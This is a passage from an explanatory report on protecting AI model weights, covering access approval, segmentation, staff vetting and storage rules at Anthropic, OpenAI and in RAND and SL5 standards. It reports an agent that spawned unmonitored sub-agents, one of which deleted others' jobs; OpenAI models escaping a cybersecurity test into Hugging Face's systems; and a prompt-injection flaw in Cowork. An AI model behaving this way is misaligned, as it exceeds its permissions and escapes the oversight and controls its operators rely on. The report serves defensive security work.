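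The second person can check the written reason, for example against a list of current projects. Investigators can later compare the reason with what the employee did.

Expiry keeps old permissions from accumulating. Suppose 200 people each need access for four hours a week. If their access were permanent, all 200 accounts would be useful to an attacker at any moment. With expiry, only about five would be (200 × 4/168). Expiry is less effective against a patient attacker, who can control an employee's laptop for two weeks and wait for the employee to make an honest request, which a second person will rightly approve. To limit the damage in that case, the permission should cover one named checkpoint and not the whole store.

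Two-party approval also relies on the second person reading the request carefully. Anthropic's experience with coding agents is discouraging, although the setting is different. Claude Code used to ask users for permission at each turn, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of those actions were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but users also paid less attention as they saw more prompts. In its February report, Anthropic judged that employees' reviews of their agents' commands were weak even against simply disguised malicious commands. It thought this was probably because almost nothing they reviewed was malicious.

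A colleague who approves access to weights sees far fewer requests, probably knows the requester and may have to explain the decision later. That should help as long as requests stay rare. If 200 people each make two requests a week, their colleagues have to read 400, nearly all of them legitimate, compared with 20 if ten people do.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", which the company defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. This includes everyone who can make a request under the two-party system. Two-party approval makes misuse by these employees harder and leaves evidence, but Anthropic does not promise that its controls will stop it.

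### How many people should have access?

A company can also reduce its risk by giving fewer people access, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much this helps. Assume, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.5% chance of compromising any given account in a year, and that the accounts are independent of each other. As in the earlier calculation for serving nodes, the chance that the attacker gets at least one of *n* accounts is:

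**1 − 0.995^n**

The chance that a company loses control of at least one account in a year is about 63% with 200 authorised people, 22% with 50 and 5% with 10. With 200 accounts that can each open the weights, the company will lose control of at least one in most years, even though each account is fairly safe.

With two-party approval, an attacker who doesn't fool anybody needs to control both the requester and the approver. If any authorised person can approve anyone else's request, that means any two accounts on the list. The chance of at least two compromises in a year is:

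**1 − 0.995^n − n × 0.005 × 0.995^(n−1)**

The result is 26% for 200 people, 2.6% for 50 and 0.1% for 10. Even these figures overstate the risk, because the attacker has to hold both accounts at the same time. If compromises happen at random times and the security team ends each one after 14 days, the chance that two overlap is about 3.5% for 200 people, 0.2% for 50 and less than 0.01% for 10.

Like serving nodes, though, real accounts are not independent. Their owners use the same login system and laptop software, and they may all receive the same convincing email. An attacker could also find a flaw in the software that manages the laptops and take over every account at once, including both the requester's and the approver's. If the yearly chance of that is 0.5%, the risk for ten people rises from less than 0.01% to about 0.5%, roughly 60 times higher.

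| Authorised people | One account is enough | Two accounts in the same year | Two accounts at the same time | Two at the same time, with the shared flaw added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 26% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% | 0.5% |

If every compromise came from the same shared flaw, neither shortening the list nor requiring a second approval would reduce the risk. The risk would be 0.5% for each account and also for the whole list, whether it had ten people on it or 200. Actual companies are somewhere between this extreme and full independence. For a given risk per account, the 63% is therefore probably too high, and the figures for two-party approval that assume independence are too low.

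A company can reduce the overlap by putting approvals on a separate system, so that a flaw in the laptop software doesn't give an attacker both halves of the decision. It can also restrict who approves. With 200 requesters and ten designated approvers, about 2,000 pairs of accounts are useful to an attacker instead of 19,900, which cuts the risk from two simultaneous compromises to roughly a tenth.

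The calculation so far assumes that approvers never make mistakes. If they approve one fraudulent request in five, and an attacker tries once with each compromised account, the yearly chance of success by this route is 1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.2)^n, where n is the number of people on the list. The chance is 18% for 200 people, 5% for 50 and 1% for 10. In each case an approver's mistake is a bigger risk than a second compromised account, even with the shared flaw included. A short list reduces the risk of such a mistake because it leaves fewer accounts to attack and gives approvers fewer requests to read.

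Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in place between tasks. Anthropic does not give the numbers, so the company cannot be placed in a row of the table.

### Programs need their own identities

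Automated accounts deserve at least as much attention as human ones, because programs load weights far more often than people do. In the earlier example of 1,000 serving nodes, every node has to load the model again when it restarts. It would be impractical for a colleague to approve each load, and nobody is there to touch a hardware key when a node restarts overnight.

The old solution was to put a password or key in a configuration file for the program to read when it starts. Such a secret may work for years and from anywhere, and anyone who can read the file has it. With a workload identity, the system that starts the program vouches for it instead:

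1. The cluster's scheduler starts a job and signs a statement of which program it is, which machine it is on and which project it belongs to.
2. The job sends the statement to an identity service, which checks the signature.
3. The identity service issues a credential that lasts for a short time, perhaps an hour.
4. The job's software renews the credential while the job is running, and the last one expires soon after it ends.

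Somebody who steals one of these credentials has little time to use it, and network source rules can confine it to the cluster.

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an ordinary key in April 2026 that let them use several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors got no weights. A key that expired after an hour would have made the access harder to maintain, though the contractors might have obtained another through the same flaw that gave them the first.

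The scheduler's statement is of little use if an attacker has tampered with the program before it starts. Anthropic uses a secure build pipeline to turn source code into finished software, and verifies signatures on what it produces. This does for servers roughly what allowlisting does for laptops. Anthropic has also started requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Both sides need to check because a weight store that accepts any caller could send the weights to an impostor, and a serving node that accepts any store could load altered weights.

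Two-party approval still has a role, but the second person reviews the code and configuration that determine which programs can load which weights, instead of approving every load. In the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, digital signatures on changes, and a designated team for each critical part. It uses Claude to help with reviews of routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

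It is also easier to list what a program needs than what a person needs, so a company can give programs much narrower rights. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Program | Rights it needs | Rights it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read its own run's latest checkpoint and write new ones | Reading other runs' checkpoints, deleting milestones |
| Reinforcement learning worker | Receive the current weights into memory | Writing weights to disk |
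| Serving software | Read one released build | Reading training checkpoints, writing to the store |
| Evaluation job | Read one named checkpoint for a few hours | Reading anything else in the store |
| Coding agent | Change its own code and run its own tests | Reading weights, changing other people's jobs |

A researcher may need to open dozens of checkpoints over a year, while a single evaluation job needs one. If the job ran with all of the researcher's access rights, a flaw in the evaluation software could expose every checkpoint the researcher can open.

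### Agents that act for an employee

AI agents are programs, but companies often treat them more like staff. An employee gives an agent a task in ordinary language and may let it work under the employee's own login. The agent can then do everything the employee can, at any hour and with many instances running at once, and its actions may be indistinguishable from the employee's in the logs.

Anthropic has quickly expanded its models' access to internal systems. It writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. In an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave the model relatively sensitive internal access, and that this increased the risk of exposing sensitive data.

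Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a design that would also suit internal agents. The agent's code runs in an isolated environment and can't leak the user's credentials, because they stay outside that environment in the computer's own password store. The environment gets a separate token for each session, with reduced rights. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own access.

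An earlier version of Cowork checked where the agent's requests were going but not whose account they used. The agent has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so those servers were permitted destinations. A malicious file in the user's folder could contain an attacker's key for the same servers, along with instructions to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. Nothing blocked the upload because it went to a permitted destination. After an outside report of the problem, Anthropic added a check that rejects any request to its servers that lacks the session's own token.

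### The agent that deleted other people's jobs

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (section 5.2.5) and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describe an incident that shows what excessive rights can lead to. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which ran without permission checks and outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted many jobs, and staff discovered the agents because of the deletions.

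Anthropic thinks the deletions were an accident and that the agent meant to remove only the jobs it had started. The company can't confirm this, because there is no monitoring record.

Whatever the cause, the agent was able to do the damage because it was allowed to delete jobs it had not started, a permission its task probably didn't require. Anthropic could have given each agent a workload identity and set the cluster to accept a deletion only from the identity that had started the job. The same command would then have deleted only the agent's own jobs, and the failed deletions would have appeared in the cluster's logs even if nobody was monitoring the agent. Such a limit works the same way whether the agent has made an honest mistake, followed a malicious instruction or acted on a goal of its own.

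Neither commentary reports that the agents touched any model weights. The same excessive permissions could have done lasting harm if weights had been involved, because staff can usually rerun a deleted job but can't recall a copy that has left the company. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have kept the agents from running without permission checks. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, its automated monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of such clusters, although the company is trying to improve this.

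Narrow rights are harder to arrange for an open-ended task, since nobody can list in advance everything the agent will need. A company could start the agent with almost no rights and let it request more, but the employee using it would then face constant prompts and probably stop reading them. Anthropic had more success with a fixed boundary. It ran Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could read files and write within its workspace but had no network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Similarly, a cluster that holds weights could let an agent act freely on its own jobs and files. For anything else, including any weight copy, an employee would have to make the request and a second person would have to approve it.

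## How does dividing systems and staff into compartments limit a break-in?

A company has to assume that its access checks will sometimes fail, because an employee will open a malicious attachment or an attacker will find a flaw in trusted software. The damage depends on the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach after compromising one account, device or system. Dividing systems and staff into compartments shrinks the blast radius, and the company can calculate by how much before a break-in happens.

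### Blast radius as a map

The calculation starts with a map of the company's systems. Every laptop, server, account and storage system is a node, and every permitted connection is an arrow from one node to another. Direction matters, because an engineer's laptop may be able to log in to a server that can't log in to the laptop. The kind of access matters too, and three kinds are enough for a simple map:

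- control: whoever controls the first machine can run commands on the second
- read: the first machine can copy certain files from the second, but can't run anything there
- message: the first machine can only send requests of a fixed kind, such as questions to a chatbot or jobs for a colleague to review

To find the blast radius, an engineer marks the compromised node, then every node that its control arrows lead to, then every node that the control arrows of those nodes lead to, and stops when a round adds nothing new. The weight copies within the attacker's reach are:

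**exposed copies = copies on the marked nodes + copies that the marked nodes can read elsewhere**

An attacker can follow a message arrow only if the software at the far end has a flaw that lets a malicious request take it over. The message arrow then works like a control arrow. The map therefore also shows roughly how hard a target is to reach, measured by the number of further flaws an attacker would need.

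Arrows change during the day. When the policy engine in the earlier example approved a four-hour evaluation job, it added a read arrow from one machine to one checkpoint, and removed it when the job ended. If nobody cancels an old permission, its arrow stays. A company that draws its map from the official design, and not from the permissions that exist in its systems, will probably underestimate the blast radius.

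### A small company with 40 copies

Suppose that a small AI company holds 40 weight copies:

- office laptops: 1, an old build that a researcher forgot to delete
- development servers: 2, for evaluations of two milestone checkpoints
- training cluster: 3, the latest checkpoints of the company's next model
- serving nodes: 20, all of the current model
- weight store: 14, made up of ten milestones and four released builds

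The company starts with a flat network, in which every machine accepts connections from every other and staff accounts work on all of them. An attacker who compromises any laptop can therefore take control of every other machine and reach all 40 copies of the model weights.

The company then divides the network into office, development, training, serving and weight-storage zones. Machines in the same zone can still control each other, but the company permits only five connections between zones:

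1. Office to development, control: engineers log in to write and test code.
2. Office to serving, message: staff use the company's own chatbot.
3. Development to training, message: engineers submit jobs, which run only after a second person has approved the code.
4. Training to storage, read and message: the cluster can read the one milestone that its current run started from, and submit new checkpoints.
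5. Serving to storage, read: the nodes can read the current build.

The weight store can't open a connection to any other zone. The table shows the number of copies exposed from each starting point. The last column gives the number if the attacker also finds the single flaw that exposes the most copies.

| Where the attacker starts | Flat network | Five zones | Five zones, plus one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
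| Office laptop | 40 | 3 | 24 |
| Development server | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Training machine | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| Serving node | 40 | 21 | 34 |
| Weight store | 40 | 14 | 14 |

The attacker can reach the forgotten build from a laptop and, by logging in to the development servers, the two evaluation copies. A flaw in the serving software would also let the attacker reach the 20 copies on the serving nodes and the build that those nodes can read from the store.

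The zones also make deleting unneeded copies much more worthwhile. If the company deletes the forgotten build and both evaluation copies, an attacker on a laptop can still reach the other 37 copies in the flat network, but can't reach any in the divided network without finding a flaw.

Segmentation protects the serving zone much less. The 21 copies within reach of a serving node are all the same model, and a thief needs only one. The serving machines need the weights to answer users, so no arrangement of zones can remove them. But the company can keep those machines from dealing directly with the internet by putting a sixth zone of gateway servers in front of them. The gateways receive users' questions, pass the text to the serving nodes and return the answers. An attacker who takes over a gateway can then send messages to the model but cannot reach any copies, although a single flaw in the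 serving software would again expose all 21.

### What separates one zone from another

Most companies start by dividing their network into zones. Firewalls and routers between the zones block every connection the company hasn't permitted, so a development server without permission can't connect to the weight store. NIST's security controls, which FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* reproduces for cloud services sold to the US government, require organisations to control traffic at "key internal managed interfaces" as well as at the outer border.

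In a cloud data centre, firewall rules are settings in the cloud provider's software, and an attacker with the right credential can edit them. A company can limit what that attacker can reach by holding separate accounts with the provider for development and weight storage. An administrator of the development account has no rights in the weight-storage account unless somebody grants them, so an attacker with that administrator's credential can rewrite every firewall rule in the development account without opening a path to the weights.

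Inside an account, programs usually run on clusters, which are groups of machines under one scheduler. A cluster's administrator can generally start a program on any machine in it and read whatever that machine can read. Programs on the same machine may also share an operating system, and a flaw there can let one program take over the others. If the company runs unfinished research code and its current model on the same cluster, the firewall around the cluster doesn't separate them. Running them on separate clusters does, but it leaves some expensive chips idle when only one cluster is busy.

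An engineer who uses the same login to administer both the development and storage accounts also links those zones, even if the network map shows them as separate. To keep them separate, the company can give the engineer two administrator identities, each with its own hardware key, and allow the storage identity to work only from a dedicated machine that has no email or web browser.

Encrypting stored weights can protect them even after someone has copied the files. If the company uses a different key for each model, a thief who copies an entire backup can't read any of it without a key, and one stolen key exposes only one model. But a serving node needs its model's key to load the weights, so encryption in storage doesn't protect them from someone who controls that node.

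The strictest published design combines most of these layers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft for RAND's highest security level, written on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies. It proposes developing and running the most sensitive models on a network that has no connection to any outside network. Within that network, the systems that need direct access to weights are in "Weight Enclaves", which are physically and logically separate from everything else. Training, serving models within the company, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and interpretability research happen inside an enclave.

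The draft allows only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature to run in an enclave, and it prohibits interactive coding there. Researchers, and AI models doing research, can try out unreviewed code in confined environments in the wider network and send questions from there to a model in an enclave. On the map, this removes the control arrows into the enclave and leaves the message arrows.

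An enclave must fit in a single building, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. An attacker who takes over one enclave therefore gets the models in it but has no direct network connection to the others. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they list this as an open question.

When the protected network connects two buildings, traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers. Two devices of the same make would share any design flaw, so an attacker who found it could defeat both.

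### How one shared system undoes the rest

Suppose the small company keeps its five zones, but an engineer uses an ordinary office laptop to access a cloud administrator account with rights over all of them. The map gains a control arrow from the office zone to the administrator account, and control arrows from there to every zone. The number of copies within reach of a laptop goes from three back to 40, even though all the firewalls still work. Even administrator rights over part of a company can spread this way, because administrators can often read the passwords and keys that programs use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that AI agents with such rights over part of OpenAI's cloud got credentials for several internal systems.

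Splitting the shared administrator account reduces what each break-in exposes, but it isn't enough in itself, because a thief who needs only one copy of a valuable model has more accounts to try. Assume again that an attacker has a 0.5% chance of compromising any given account in a year. With one shared account, the chance of losing a valuable model by this route is 0.5%. With a separate account for each zone, the training, serving and storage administrators can each reach a valuable model, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.995^3, or about 1.5%.

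Separate accounts help because the company can protect them more strictly than a shared one. Somebody needs the shared account every day for routine work, but the storage administrator may need theirs only twice a month, so requiring a dedicated machine and a second person's approval is a small burden. If such measures cut the risk for each of the three accounts to 0.05%, the combined risk falls to about 0.15%.

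Deployment systems create the same problem without any human administrator. A deployment system installs finished code on servers, so it usually has a control arrow to each of them. If one system serves all five zones and installs whatever an engineer sends it, an attacker can go from a laptop to a development server, then to the deployment system and on to the weight store. If a second person must approve each change, the arrow leading to the deployment system becomes a message arrow. But the arrows leading out of it are still control arrows, and an attacker who takes over the deployment server can skip the review.

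In a safer design, machines in the weight-storage zone fetch finished packages from the deployment system, which can't push packages to them. Before installing a package, each machine checks that it was signed with a key the deployment system doesn't hold. An attacker who controls the deployment server can then withhold updates or offer an old package, but can't install new code of their own on the weight store.

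Several other systems tend to have arrows to every zone on the map. Backup software has to read everything it backs up. Security monitoring programs often run with full rights on every machine. A package cache, which keeps local copies of outside software so that servers needn't download it from the internet, accepts requests from all over the company. These systems are easy to leave off the map because no team thinks of them as part of its own zone. The company can test how much each node matters by removing the nodes one at a time and recounting the exposed copies. If removing one node cuts the count from 40 to three, the company should either split that node or defend it as heavily as the weight store.

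### Need-to-know and the military tradition

Employees can also be drawn as nodes, with arrows to the files and systems they can reach. Militaries restrict those arrows with two tests. A security clearance means an official has judged the person trustworthy enough for secrets of a certain grade. Need-to-know means the person's present work requires a particular secret. A compartment enforces need-to-know with a list of names, and people who aren't on the list can't get in, whatever their rank.

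The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, is a famous early example of compartmentalisation. Most of its workers knew only what their own task required. Its counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, painters and exterminators, and one worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, according to FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US*. Soviet spies penetrated the project anyway. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory whose job was to work on the bomb's design. Need-to-know rules couldn't keep the design from him, and they have the same limit for an AI researcher whose project requires the model weights.

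In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the American research organisation MITRE, turned the military's practice into rules that a computer can enforce. In their model every file has a label, and so does every session in which a person or program works. A label consists of a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another under this condition:

**A dominates B if level(A) ≥ level(B) and A's compartments include all of B's**

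A session can read a file only if the session's label dominates the file's, a rule usually called "no read up". It can write to a file only if the file's label dominates the session's, which is called "no write down".

Suppose a company is developing two models, Alder and Birch, and labels an Alder checkpoint as level 4 with the compartment {Alder}. A researcher with the same label can read it, but a level 4 researcher with the compartment {Birch} can't. Neither can a chief executive at level 5 with no compartments, because reading the checkpoint requires the Alder compartment as well as a high enough level.

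The second rule matters most when a program does something its user didn't intend. If an attacker hides malicious code in the Alder researcher's job, the code can read the checkpoint, since the researcher can. But it can't write the weights to a folder that ordinary office staff can open, because the folder's label is lower than the job's.

New copies need labels too. A compressed build of Alder should have the same label as the original. A model that merges Alder and Birch should be labelled with both compartments, so that only people with access to both can open it. Labels therefore tend to become more restrictive as developers combine models, and somebody needs the authority to remove restrictions that no longer serve a purpose.

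Bell and LaPadula's rules suit storing weights better than serving them. A serving node reads the company's most secret files and sends text to the public, which the "no write down" rule forbids. Bell and LaPadula exempt certain trusted programs from this rule, so an AI company that followed their approach would have to exempt its serving software and find another way to make sure that only text goes out. The rules also protect only secrecy. They let a session with a low label write to a file with a higher one, so a company needs a further rule to stop a junior account from overwriting a checkpoint.

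### Sensitivity levels for staff

The SL5 Task Force has adapted security clearances for private companies as five Sensitivity Levels (SenL). In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, a company assigns every position a level based on the access the position gives to sensitive models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights. People at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances.

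| Tier | Obligations | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledging that the company monitors staff | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring than at the lower tiers |
| SenL-4 | Acknowledging two-party approval, giving notice of travel | Interviews with the person and with referees |
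| SenL-5 | Special procedures for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, new screening every 13 months |

At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. SenL-5 custodians also control entry to the rooms that house the protected network. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and a custodian must escort anyone below SenL-5, including SenL-4 employees and repair technicians.

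One of the draft's co-authors, who posts on the forum Hacker News as luiscosio, described SenL instead as labels for assets such as weights, training data and agent tools. Each label would determine who can use the asset, where it can run and what the company must log. In practice a company needs to label both positions and assets, just as Bell and LaPadula's rules compare the label on a session with the label on a file. If only positions have tiers, a forgotten compressed build has no label to show systems that it requires SenL-5.

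Tiers alone also let an attacker reach a lot through one custodian. If a company has 12 custodians and four sensitive models, and SenL-5 opens everything, an attacker who coerces one custodian has a foothold on all four models. If the company instead assigns three custodians to each model, the attacker has a foothold on only one. The drawback is that when two of the three are unavailable, that model no longer has two custodians to check each other's work.

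Private companies can't search government intelligence files when they vet custodians, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is adequate. In a later revision, the SL5 Task Force describes two routes for the highest tiers. Companies could rely on government investigators, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new laws, or use SenL by themselves. The US government has shown some interest in the first route. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one form of support.

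### Compartments for knowledge

Weights are files, so a company can keep a fairly complete record of who can reach them. Knowledge about how to build a model is harder to track. RAND's study of algorithmic insights calls compartmentalisation a core principle for protecting research methods, but points out that these methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. When an employee moves to another team, the company can cancel their access to the old checkpoints within minutes, but the employee still remembers what they learned.

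Need-to-know rules still help protect weights indirectly, because an attacker has to find out where the copies are, which accounts can open them and who approves access requests. If every employee can read the design documents for the weight store, an attacker who compromises one laptop can learn how the whole system is designed, even if that laptop can't reach any of the copies. A company shouldn't rely on the design staying secret, but it has little reason to share the documents with staff who never use them.

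### OpenAI's research environments

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it divides its research systems. Its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) shows most of the layers at an early stage, though the design has since changed a good deal. The company trained its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and managed its clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler. Kubernetes rules limited what each research job could do. Network rules limited what it could contact and allowed outside connections only to destinations on an approved list. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the operating system of its host machine.

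Researchers requested access to storage containing weights through AccessManager, a service OpenAI had built. More than one person had to approve each request, and the permission expired after a set time. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to people making requests, so that they wouldn't ask for a broad role out of convenience. A human still had to approve the choice. The suggestions address a common reason employees get access they don't need, which is that they rarely know the smallest permission that would do.

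OpenAI's 2024 design also restricted who could create or start the pipelines that change its infrastructure, and more than one person had to approve code before it went into use. Automated checks compared the infrastructure with its intended configuration, usually several times a day, so an unauthorised change might not last long. OpenAI said that it sometimes had to allow exceptions for research, and that it used other controls to compensate.

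In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security considerably. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025). The other coverage follows the same report, so it adds detail but little independent confirmation.

OpenAI staff could now work only on projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice known inside the company as "information tenting". During the development of the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only employees with access to the project could discuss it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the company also moved its most sensitive technology to computers that never connect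 to the internet, and blocked outside connections unless somebody had explicitly approved them. OpenAI had described the same rule on outside connections for its research environment a year earlier, and may have extended it to more of the company.

OpenAI's early tents were apparently too coarse. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, and OpenAI has since refined the policy. Coarse compartments frustrate staff and are poor security. An employee who needs one document has to be given access to the whole project, and an attacker who compromises that employee gets the same access.

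OpenAI tightened its security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, though OpenAI said it wasn't reacting to any single incident. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Compartments would have done little to prevent that, because a distiller gets the answers by querying the model like any other user, without access to the weights.

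OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later policy document, lists protections for unreleased weights that mostly continue the 2024 design. They include encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logs.

A larger change came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The machines running the test had no direct internet access. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that this restriction wasn't enough, because the test programs could reach shared services that were connected to the internet and exploit them to get out.

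In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an attacker, or a model, may take over any single program, service or machine. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and so shares less with its host than the containers of 2024 did. One set of network controls surrounds the virtual machine, and a second, independent set surrounds the cluster. OpenAI has also added controls to prevent programs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, which would let an attacker open new connections. OpenAI says that even if an entire cluster is compromised, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward".

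OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that high-risk programs can still reach. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries regularly. These tests should help keep the map of access paths accurate, since every new service or temporary exception can add an unintended path.

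Most of these changes remove routes that start at a research program. OpenAI still depends heavily on approvals, expiring permissions and separate administrator rights against an attacker who starts from an engineer's laptop. The rebuilding was also unfinished when OpenAI described it on 18 August. Some training and evaluation of Astra, the model that prompted the strictest rules, already met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments.

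## How do storage rules and traffic limits keep a copy in place?

Compartments limit who can reach a weight copy, but they don't stop a person or program inside the compartment from copying it somewhere less secure. Companies prevent this with storage rules that restrict where copies can exist and traffic limits that restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

RAND's main advice on storage is to centralise all copies on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. RAND introduces this measure at SL2 and calls it a prerequisite for many other controls. A company can't log access to a copy, encrypt it or delete it on time if the security team doesn't know which server holds it.

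### RAND's storage rules, level by level

| Level | Where copies can be | Making another copy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with standard cloud providers, with at least 128-bit encryption where possible | No specific rule | Relevant groups of employees, with a log |
| SL2 | Only on servers, with at least 256-bit encryption and keys in a key management system | The company blocks copies that break the rules, or searches for them regularly | Relevant employees, using hardware security keys |
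| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less secure use | Several people approve each copy, including a senior executive | Restricted interfaces only, and at most 20 people who can make copies |
| SL4 | Physically separate set-ups with a hardware limit on output | As at SL3 | Through special-purpose hardware that accepts only simple requests |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof modules | As at SL3, within the isolated network or modules | Nobody works on the system alone |

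The biggest change comes at SL3. At SL2 an authorised researcher can still open the weights as files. At SL3 nobody has direct read access to any copy, because anyone who can read a file can also copy it. Staff use one of three kinds of interface instead:

- reviewed functions, which return only text or the values that a particular kind of training needs
- a capped environment, where up to 100 people can run any code they like but can take out only a little data
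- an isolated room, where up to 50 people can work freely on a computer with no outside connections, and nobody can bring storage devices in or out

RAND acknowledges that many workflows satisfy none of these, including popular software for debugging and interpretability. Its experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or infeasible.

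The example figures for the capped environment aren't quite consistent. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, but also suggests allowing each researcher 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need about 42 years to take out the 0.5 TB four-bit version of the trillion-parameter model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only ten months. A company therefore needs the overall cap as well as the individual quotas.

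### One strong store or many weak ones?

Suppose that a company keeps its best model in *n* stores, and that each has a chance *q* of theft in a year, independently of the others. The formula used earlier for serving nodes and staff accounts then gives the chance of losing the model:

**1 − (1 − q)^n**

If ten stores each carry a 2% risk of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 18%. Moving everything into one store with the same risk cuts that chance to 2%, and strengthening the store could cut it further, to 0.5%. Most of the improvement comes from having fewer stores. As with serving nodes, the stores aren't fully independent, so 18% is probably too high.

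A central store helps less if the ten separate stores hold ten different models. Thieves then take an average of 0.2 models a year (10 × 0.02). A central store with a 2% annual risk gives the same average, because a thief who gets in can take all ten. The company therefore gains only if the central store is better protected than the separate ones, and that store may also attract more determined attackers.

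Centralising also reduces redundancy. If a fire or hardware failure has a 1% chance of destroying each store in a year, a company's chance of losing its own model is 1% with one store, 0.01% with two independent stores and 0.0001% with three. The risk of theft, at 0.5% per store, rises to about 1% with two and 1.5% with three. Two well-protected stores in different buildings therefore seem a reasonable compromise for most models. One of them should reject delete commands from everyday administrator accounts, since a mistaken command could otherwise erase both copies.

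### A register of copies

To enforce any of these rules, a company needs a list of the copies that should exist. For each copy, the list might record the model, format, location, owner, purpose, encryption key, source copy and deletion date.

A register is most reliable when software fills it in automatically. If only one service has permission to copy weights, that service can record each copy before making it and reject any request that lacks an owner or a deletion date.

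The security team then compares the register with what is actually in storage. File fingerprints identify exact duplicates, but a compressed build has a different fingerprint from the original, so the team also has to search for unusually large files and folders. It can also check storage totals. The small company in the earlier example has ten milestones and four released builds in its weight store. At 14 TB per milestone and 2 TB per build, they should take up 148 TB. If the measured total is 150 TB, someone needs to explain the other 2 TB, which is the size of a 16-bit copy of the model. None of these searches will find a copy on a disconnected drive.

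RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee can access, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. Many experts consider such decoys ineffective.

### Cloud rules on where weights can go

In a cloud service, an employee can create a storage location in seconds and copy terabytes into it. A wrong setting can then expose the data to everyone. RAND's examples of configuration failures include an Amazon storage location that exposed data on 123 million US households and an accident in which Microsoft AI researchers exposed 38 TB of confidential data.

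The large cloud providers let a company set rules for all its accounts at once, which the administrators of individual accounts can't override. For weights, three such rules are useful:

1. Machines that can read weights can write only to storage locations on an approved list.
2. Those locations reject requests from outside approved networks, even with a valid credential.
3. Nobody can make an approved location public or share it with an account outside the company.

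The approved list has to name individual locations, not just the provider's storage service. Otherwise an attacker can send a copy to their own account with the same provider, which is how the flaw in Cowork worked.

Storage rules control where files go but don't check their contents. A training job has to write its logs somewhere, and the storage service can't easily tell whether a file labelled as a log contains weights. The company can reduce this risk by limiting how much each job may write there, so that a log location that normally receives 2 GB a day would not accept 500 GB.

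### Encryption and key release

Encryption protects a stored copy only if the keys are somewhere else. A common arrangement uses two kinds of key:

1. The program that stores the copy generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. A key management system encrypts the data key with a master key, which never leaves that system.
3. The program stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the plain one.
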